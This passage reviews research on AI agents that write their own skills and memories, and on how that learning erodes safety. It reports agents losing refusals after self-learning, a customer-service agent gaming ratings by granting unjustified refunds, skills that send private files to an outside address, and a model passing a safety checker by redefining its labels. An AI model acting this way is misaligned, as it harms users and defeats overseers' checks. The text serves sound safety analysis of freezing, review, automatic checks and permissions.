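4. The agent stores a successful program with a numerical summary of its description. For later tasks, it retrieves the five programs whose descriptions fit best, and GPT-4 can use them in new programs.

GPT-4's weights never change, so people can read the new skills as code. The library also helped. In a new world with an empty inventory, the agent needed an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting for each of four unfamiliar tasks, compared with 26 to 36 without the library. (Wang and colleagues ran each task only three times.)

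However, before storing a program, Voyager checks only whether it did its task. A program that got its materials by demolishing another player's house would pass. Voyager also isn't restricted to lookup, since GPT-4 still writes new programs. Like Schoppers's cache, the library reduces the amount of planning needed, but the planner remains available.

### Skills and memory in current agents

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a folder of instructions, scripts and other resources that an agent loads when it needs them. Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025, and Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI added skills to the documentation for its coding agent, Codex, two days later. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, counted about two million skills in community collections.

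The agent first sees only each skill's name and a one-line description, then decides which skills to read in full. An observer who knows the library therefore doesn't know which skills the agent will use. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), Claude passed 55.4% of tasks when told to load all the relevant skills, and 51.2% when it chose which skills to load.

Agents can write skills in this format too. Hermes, an agent made by Nous Research, saves and edits them with its own tool. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, each change needs the user's approval only if the user has turned that setting on. In *Evo-Harness* (2026), a second model, the curator, accepts, merges or skips each proposed skill and keeps at most five general skills and five for each type of task. *SkillOS* (2026) trains a curator but not the model that does the tasks. A small library is easier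 to inspect, but its contents may change after every batch of tasks.

Memory systems store experience more loosely, as summaries of past attempts or notes on what worked. The agent adds these to the model's input on later tasks, so they can change its behaviour even though they are not plans.

### What one new skill adds

An agent with 20 skills can use five in a row, with repeats allowed, in 20^5 = 3,200,000 ways. Adding one skill raises this to 21^5 = 4,084,101. The 884,101 additional sequences all contain the new skill and make up 22% of the total. For sequences of ten, the share is 39%. Even if a tester had tried every sequence of the original 20 skills, they would have tried none of the new sequences, and Gordon's theorems give no guarantee for added behaviour.

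As with the delivery robot's parcel tray, a single proof about the new skill might still cover all the new sequences, but only if each skill behaves the same way whatever else is in the library.

Skills written in prose may not meet that condition, because the model reads several together and interprets them. If the agent retrieves only the five best matches, a new skill can also displace an old one. If the old skill included an instruction to ask the user before sending files, the agent may now send them without asking, even if it never follows the new skill. The original 3,200,000 sequences may then also need retesting.

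### Whether agents write useful skills

Li and colleagues compared human-written and self-written skills on 87 tasks, each with an automatic test of the result. In the self-written condition, the agent wrote skills in one session without solving the task, then attempted the task with them in a fresh session.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
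| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The self-written skills made all three agents perform worse, though the skills' content was not always the cause. In ten of the twelve Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues audited, the second session never opened the skills. In another case, a skill presented millimetres as the definite unit of a 3D scan, and the agent that followed it gave an answer that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The benchmark's maintainers later accepted the millimetre reading, so the test was partly at fault. In the clearest success, the skill was an answer key listing the exact items that the test would check.

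By July 2026, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) had called language models' inability to write good skills the central empirical fact of the year. Later results are better when the agent repeatedly revises its skills. In *Skill∞* (2026), the pass rate was 60.7% with revised skills, 56.4% with human-written skills, 45.5% with no skills and 42.9% with skills the agent wrote in one pass. *SkillEvolver* (2026) had also found that revised skills did better than human-written ones overall, though worse on 21 of 83 tasks. When *Skill∞* retested the *SkillEvolver* method, its pass rate was 54.5%, slightly below the rate for human-written skills.

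The benefit of self-written skills varies between studies. In *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026), they beat having no skills but did worse than human-written ones. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) found no significant gain on 56 data-science tasks when the researchers put generated skills directly into the prompt. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) reports that SkillsBench has changed between studies, so SkillsBench scores from different papers are not directly comparable. Agents can evidently write useful skills in some settings, but the best results come from repeated revision, and someone may have to check each revision.

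### Safety before and after learning

A skill can work as intended and still make the agent less safe. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied this harmful drift, which they call misevolution, in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They let agents change one of four parts: the model's weights, the memory, the tools or the workflow.

To study changes to the weights, Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on tasks the models set themselves. All the models became less safe, even though the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually in two models that the researchers followed through 200 training steps.

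Shao and colleagues tested memory with a coding agent that spent three rounds repairing ordinary software and summarising strategies that worked. They tested workflows with an optimiser that spent 20 rounds rearranging a second agent's steps to solve ordinary programming problems. They then asked both agents for harmful programs.

| Part changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Harmful requests fulfilled before | Harmful requests fulfilled after |
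|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The new workflow generated three programs independently and combined the results. The combining step favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request could be the most harmful. An inspector who read only the list of steps would probably have approved the workflow, because it looked harmless.

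The test of tools used pairs of tasks. The first might lead an agent to write a tool for unpacking archives, and the second might ask it to unpack an archive built to overwrite files elsewhere. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. The test had no baseline, and its cases targeted known weaknesses, so the result doesn't estimate how often ordinary use would cause harm.

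Drift can also be sudden. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent's safety stayed stable for 50 rounds. The agent then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed, and an evaluation at round 50 would not have predicted this.

Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original rate.

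### Harm that carries over to a later task

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary requests after harmful learning, whereas Shao and colleagues tested harmful requests after mostly ordinary learning. In the paper's example, a user asks a coding agent to set up a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard procedure. Much later, someone asks only for the standard scripts on a new copy of the project, and the agent finds the stored skill and sends out the private files again.

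The experiment used 25 series of 21 tasks. In each series, nine malicious tasks alternated with nine harmless ones, followed by three more harmless tasks in a new session that kept only the skill library. The experiment tested 21 combinations of four agents and various methods for updating skills, all using the same language model. Every combination stored unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there.

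When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. In a separate test of two combinations, however, harm was 16.0% without any malicious tasks. It rose to 35.3% after three malicious tasks and 41.3% after nine, so most of the increase occurred within the first three.

Their baseline was an agent whose library never changed, not one with human-written skills, so the experiment shows a danger of storing new skills but not that people write safer ones. People can write malicious tools too. When Shao and colleagues hid harmful code in copies of popular software projects, the best of six models refused to turn those copies into tools only 7.28% of the time.

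### Temporal-logic rules for self-written skills

*VASO* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) brings back something close to Gordon's checks by attaching exact rules to each skill that a language model writes for a robot. Each skill has fixed safety rules, a rule for its own goal, a template for writing plans, and a set of labels. The labels are functions that turn sensor readings and commands into true or false statements.

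The rules use temporal logic, which can express when something must happen. For example,

G(people_observed → X stop)

means that whenever the robot observes people, its next action is to stop. G stands for "at every step" and X for "at the next step".

VASO first checks that a skill's goal is compatible with the safety rules. For example, a drone skill that requires a height of 12 metres contradicts a rule to stay below 10, so the language model has to rewrite it. Initially, 89% of skills passed, and 97% passed after one revision. But passing means only that some possible run satisfies all the rules.

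The second check covers behaviour. A language model uses the skill to write a plan, and VASO converts the plan into states and transitions for a model checker. If the plan can break a rule, the checker returns a counterexample. VASO turns this into written feedback, such as "violate specification" followed by the rule, and the language model revises the skill, which can also improve later plans.

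Yang and colleagues tested VASO on a wheeled robot and a drone, with 11 rules and 400 plans. Tasks included driving a route, finding an object, going around an obstacle and flying in a square. Plans from the improved skills complied with the rules 97.2% of the time. Other comparisons in the paper give 96.6% and about 95%. When the tasks were reworded, four skills scored 92–100% for safety and completed 80–96% of tasks.

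This is good average compliance, but it doesn't bound the robot's behaviour. Yang and colleagues score a plan by the share of rules it satisfies, so a plan with a high score can still break a rule. If each of the drone's six rules failed independently in 2.8% of plans, about 16% of plans would break at least one. A bound would require the robot to refuse every plan that failed the check.

Even that bound would depend on the labels. If the camera misses a person in a dark corridor, "people_observed" is false and the robot can keep moving without breaking the stopping rule. The same happens if the label has the detector look for the wrong kind of object. In VASO, a language model writes the labels and nobody verifies them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake in the labels can invalidate the guarantee. They also assume that skills run one at a time, so the checks don't cover a robot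 that drives and moves its arm at the same time.

VASO also revises the part of the skill that contains the labels. A language model could therefore pass the checker by making the robot stop for people or by redefining "people_observed" so that fewer things count. Gordon required that learning not change the checker or its properties, and a label is effectively part of the property. In Yang and colleagues' tests, hand-written labels gave similar results, which is some evidence that the automatic ones were reasonable. A cautious developer could write the labels by hand and keep them fixed.

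### Four ways to control a growing library

Developers can freeze the skill library, review new skills by hand, check them automatically, or limit what any skill can do. These measures control different things, so none replaces another.

Freezing prevents new skills from carrying harm forward. In Mao and colleagues' tests, agents with fixed libraries caused almost no harm on ordinary tasks, but they still completed 44–65% of the malicious tasks. A frozen library doesn't limit the programs a model writes for immediate use, or its choice and order of existing skills. Developers also have to freeze the memory and enforce the restriction outside the agent. Nous Research warns that Hermes can edit skills in shared external folders unless file-system permissions prevent it. (Fixing the plan for each request, as CaMeL does, offers little protection if the model reads an unsafe skill before writing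 the plan.)

A person can review and approve each skill before the agent stores it. This can catch an obvious instruction to send private files to a stranger, but Mao and colleagues found that unsafe steps often looked legitimate. On a scale where 5 was the hardest for a reviewer to recognise, unsafe skills averaged around 4 in many of the combinations. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, states that human evaluation "does not scale". A reviewer who reads the 21st skill also has not examined the 884,101 sequences that contain it.

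Automatic checks can keep up with more new skills. Mao and colleagues built SafeEvolve, in which one model looks for unsafe passages and another deletes or narrows them. It also tracks harm after agents use a skill, and retires skills with bad records. In tests on one agent, SafeEvolve reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agent also completed fewer ordinary tasks there, 40.7% instead of 53.3%. With a version designed to preserve more useful steps, harm was 5.3% and the agent completed 52.0% of tasks. With the original SafeEvolve, 18.8% of the skills the agents wrote were still unsafe.

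SafeEvolve's deletions resemble the changes that Gordon proved safe, but her proof doesn't apply to skills written in prose. Deleting the sentence "ask before sending" from a skill can add a possible run in which the agent sends without asking. SafeEvolve is meant to delete only unsafe passages, but it relies on a language model to identify them.

Checking a skill before it is stored can also miss dangers that arise only when the agent reuses it. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, an agent wrote a tool to remove names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records. When the agent later used it on medical records, the tool left in ages and postal codes, which can identify patients. The tool may have been good enough for customer records, so a developer would have to check it again when the agent applied it to a new kind of data.

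Permissions limit an agent whatever its library contains. An agent that can connect only to approved addresses cannot send private files anywhere else, whether the instruction comes from an old skill, a new skill or a memory. The skills standard has an experimental field that lists the tools a skill may use, but Willison notes that support may vary between agents. The field is also in the skill's own file, so an agent that writes its own skills could grant itself more tools, and developers need to set the limits somewhere the agent cannot edit.

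An agent with restricted permissions can still do harm through the actions it is allowed to take. Suppose the customer-service agent can issue at most 200 refunds a day, each of up to £50. It can then pay out no more than £10,000 a day, whatever it has learned about refunds and ratings, but all 200 refunds might be unjustified.
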